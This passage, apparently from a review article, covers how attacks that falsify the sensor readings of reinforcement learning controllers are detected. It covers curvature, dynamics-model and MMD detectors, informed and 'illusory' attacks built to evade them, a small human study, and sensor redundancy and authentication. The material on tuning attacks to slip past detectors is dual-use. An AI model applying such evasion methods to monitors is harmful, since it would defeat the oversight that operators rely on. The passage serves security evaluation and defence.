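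Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who had full access to both networks and tried to mislead them along with the policy. The reward fell by a further 28% in the worst of 40 cases, but rose in 23 of them, by up to 63%. The researchers attribute the rises to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector together, and to the randomness built into both networks. But an informed attacker can always use the original attack instead, so the best informed attack does at least as much harm as the uninformed one. The informed attacks in these tests were therefore often far from the strongest possible, and the 28% may understate the risk.

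### The curvature of the policy's loss

The three detectors above need a history of readings or actions. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, use only the current image and the policy network itself. They start from a *loss*, which measures how unsure the policy is of its preferred action a* in state s:

J(s) = −ln π(a* | s)

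The loss is 0.11 if the policy gives its preferred action a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gives it 0.5. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every possible image is a location. The detector moves a small step η away from the current image and compares the true height there with the height that the slope alone would predict:

L(s) = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s)·η]

Here ∇J(s) is the slope, and both heights are calculated for the action preferred at s. If the slope were constant, L would be zero. A negative L means the landscape curves downwards.

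J should curve downwards less at falsified images than at normal ones, because of how attackers find them. An attacker typically searches for an image that is close to the true one but makes the policy confident in a wrong action. This means minimising J(s) + D(s), where D is a penalty for distance from the true image. At a minimum, the sum cannot curve downwards in any direction, so if the curvature of D is at most c, the curvature of J must be at least −c. This limit does not apply to normal images, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the images.

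Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks do not always reach a local minimum, so the proof is only a guide to what to expect. In experiments on seven Atari games, L was generally negative for normal images and clearly higher for falsified ones, as the proof predicts. The detector raises an alarm when L is too many standard deviations from its normal average. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal images, it caught between 87% and 100% of images altered by three simple gradient-based attacks.

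The Carlini–Wagner attack was harder to detect. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tested a version of it that tried to keep L low. The table gives the share of altered images that the detector caught:

| Game | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker aware of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 91% | 65% |
| RoadRunner | 99% | 85% |
| Alien | 95% | 45% |
| Seaquest | 72% | 38% |
| Boxing | 86% | 71% |
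| Pong | 85% | 71% |
| Robotank | 71% | 66% |

On average, detection fell from 86% to 63%. The researchers considered only attacks that kept at least 90% of their original impact, and they found that attacks became harder to detect as they lost more of that impact. An attacker willing to lose more than 10% might therefore evade detection more often than the table shows.

The choice of informed attack also matters. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature detector caught 86% to 99% of the images altered by a different informed attack, which had reduced an older image detector's detection rate to less than 2%. If they had tested only that attack, their detector would have looked almost immune.

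These figures are for single images. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would produce at least one false alarm in about 95% of normal 300-step episodes, so an operator would have to wait for several alarms close together before acting. That would work against an attacker who alters every image but miss one who alters only one or two.

### A learned model of the dynamics

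A controller's readings should change from one step to the next in ways that fit the physics of the machine. In 2023, Haider and colleagues published a detector that learns a probabilistic model of these dynamics from normal operation and gives each step an anomaly score. Franzmeyer and colleagues used this detector to test their illusory attacks, which try to keep the victim's record statistically close to normal.

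The detector only produces scores, so Franzmeyer and colleagues added a CUSUM rule, the running total described earlier, which raises a false alarm in about 3% of episodes. Suppose normal steps score 1.0 on average and the next four score 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.6. The differences from the average are 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so the running total goes from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the alarm sounds at the fourth step, although no single score is very high.

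The researchers tested four tasks, with 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The table shows the share of episodes flagged and the victim's average return. The conventional attack is an adversary trained to lower the return without regard to detection. It and the bounded illusory attack had a budget of 0.2, while the perfect illusory attack had a budget of 1:

| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Bounded illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
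|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% / −189 | 100% / −1,387 | 3.6% / −980 | 3.0% / −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2% / 500 | 100% / 9 | 3.7% / 11 | 3.1% / 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% / 2,595 | 100% / −1,644 | 0% / −241 | 2.9% / 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8% / 958 | 95.6% / −762 | 1.6% / −261 | 3.1% / 679 |

The detector also caught the minimum-norm attack in every CartPole episode at this budget. At the smaller budget of 0.05, it flagged 76% to 100% of episodes under conventional attacks and at most 1.5% under bounded illusory attacks. Smaller changes therefore helped conventional attackers only a little.

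The attacker scores zero for flagged episodes under the rule described earlier. In Hopper, the conventional attack lowered the return by about 1,720 points, but only the 4.4% of episodes that escaped detection would count. If those episodes were typical, the counted loss would average about 76 points across all episodes. The bounded illusory attack lowered the return by about 1,220 points, and nearly all of that loss would count. Without an effective response to the alarm, the conventional attack would still do more harm.

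The comparison also favours the bounded illusory attack, because the researchers tuned only this attack to the detector. Part of the gap may therefore come from this tuning and not from the statistical constraint. The perfect attacks give cleaner evidence, because they were designed without information about the detector. The detector flagged them about as often as normal episodes, as the theory requires.

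The zero alarms for HalfCheetah show a weakness in the bounded attack. Normal operation triggers an alarm in about 3% of episodes, so 100 episodes in a row without one should happen only about 4% of the time. An operator who counted alarms over several hundred episodes could notice that there were too few. The attacked record was too regular to be normal, but the detector looked only for high scores and so could not detect this.

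### What ten people noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to watch short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. Each participant first saw a normal example, then judged whether each later clip showed the same system. Each task had six clips for each type of attack and six without an attack. The Pendulum clips lasted 100 frames and the CartPole clips ten.

Participants judged 81% of clips suspicious under the conventional attack and 83% under the minimum-norm attack. They judged 32% suspicious under bounded illusory attacks and 34% when there was no attack. People found the illusory attacks much harder to notice in these clips, and the gap of almost 50 points between conventional and illusory attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

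The researchers went further and concluded that participants could not distinguish illusory attacks from normal operation. They based this on a statistical test that found no significant difference, but a small study can easily miss a real one. The published percentages fit 108 answers per condition, the number nine participants would give, although the study describes ten. If these answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 14 percentage points fewer suspicious verdicts under attack to 11 points more.

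For Pendulum alone, participants flagged 37% of illusory clips and 31.5% of normal ones, and the interval for the difference extends to 23 points. A study would need about 370 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The paper's uncertainties don't help, because each is a third of the percentage beside it. One is ±32 points on a share of 96%, which is too large to be the standard deviation of values between 0 and 100 that average 96.

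The participants also rejected a third of the normal clips, so they were not reliable judges of what normal looked like. Operators might do better because they watch the same machine every day, for longer than ten frames at a time, or worse because attacks would be rare and nobody would have asked them to look for differences.

### Single readings and successive differences

A test on more realistic data shows that detection depends heavily on which statistic the operator chooses. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes attacks on a controller that charges and discharges a building's battery. The controller receives 31 readings, including weather, solar generation, electricity prices and power use. The simulator uses records from real homes in California.

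To check whether an attack was easy to detect, they used *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two collections of readings. The test uses a function k that measures how similar two readings are. For normal readings x and x′ and suspect readings y and y′, it calculates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all pairs. If both collections come from the same distribution, readings are as similar across the collections as within them, and the result is zero. For suitable choices of k, it is zero only in that case.

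With a carefully chosen perturbation bound, the attack significantly increased power use even though the attacked readings did not differ significantly from the originals. The absolute differences between successive readings, however, had a distinct distribution, so an operator who compared these differences could still have detected the attack.

A comparison of single readings ignores their order. Suppose a building normally uses 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3 kilowatts in successive hours. The sequence 4, 2, 5, 3, 4, 3 contains the same values, so no test that ignores order can tell the two apart. But the normal sequence changes by 1 kilowatt every hour, while the other changes by as much as 3.

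Broda-Milian and colleagues treat MMD as a check for trivially detectable attacks, because earlier work showed that it catches weak attacks and misses stronger ones. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that an attack is stealthy. Their strongest attack, which pushed the controller towards the worst action at every step, more than tripled power consumption but visibly distorted the readings. The practical danger comes from attacks of intermediate strength, which do moderate damage for a long time.

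### Testing against an informed attacker

An attacker can usually falsify a reading in many ways that would cause similar harm. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector picks the most harmful one, which may be conspicuous, while one who does know can pick one that the detector classifies as normal. Testing a detector only against attackers who don't know about it measures how conspicuous existing attacks are, but is weak evidence of how well the detector protects the machine.

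Suppose an attacker has three options:

| False reading | Harm if undetected | Chance of detection | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Second | 9 | 60% | 3.6 |
| Third | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |

The expected harm is calculated as if detected attacks do no harm. An attacker unaware of the detector would choose the first option, so a test using that attack would suggest that the detector removes 95% of the harm. An attacker who knows about the detector would choose the third option and still do 72% of the harm possible without any detector. The detector's weakest point matters most, and averaging its results over older attacks will not reveal it.

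A fair test must therefore state what the attacker knows: the policy, the type of detector, its trained parameters, its threshold, or all of them. It should also describe how thoroughly the researchers searched for an attack that evades the detector. The rising rewards in Xiong and colleagues' tests are a useful warning sign because they show that a search failed.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set their false-alarm rate per image, while Franzmeyer and colleagues set theirs per episode, so their detection rates are not comparable. False alarms per day may be the most useful common unit for an operator. At a false-alarm rate of 3% per episode, a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day, each one an episode, would cause about six false alarms a day.

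The test should also measure the delay before an alarm and the harm the attack has done by then. Franzmeyer and colleagues report the share of episodes flagged but not the delay.

### Sensors and channels the attacker cannot reach

No test of the controller's own record can detect a perfect illusory attack, so Franzmeyer and colleagues call for protecting the sensors and the channels that carry their readings, as well as improving detectors.

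One option is *redundancy*, measuring the same quantity with more than one sensor. Suppose the lane-keeping car has two position sensors, each with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The difference between their readings normally has a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres. The one-metre error in the mirrored journey would be about seven times that.

A car with two sensors can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. If it has three, it can use the middle reading, so an attacker who controls only one sensor cannot push the car's estimate outside the range of the two uncompromised readings. Small falsifications can still go undetected because sensors normally disagree slightly.

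The sensors must also fail independently. Two cameras pointed at the same altered road sign will give the same wrong reading, and two sensors that share a cable may both be open to the same attacker. Using sensors that work on different physical principles helps, but not always. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite attacks on driving systems that use both cameras and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light.

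The other option is to authenticate the channel between sensor and controller. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading and sends the code with the reading. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for a false reading, even one that fits the physics. Each message also needs a counter or timestamp so that the controller can reject genuine readings that an attacker has recorded and resent.

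Authentication is often missing in practice. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that two communication protocols used in energy systems, SunSpec Modbus and DNP3, are vulnerable to attackers on the local network, who can capture and change data on its way to the controller. Authentication would stop them from changing the data unnoticed, but it would not stop the other routes they mention, such as compromised sensor firmware or tampering during manufacture, because a corrupted sensor would attach a valid code to a false reading. It also would not stop an attacker who alters what a working sensor observes, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.
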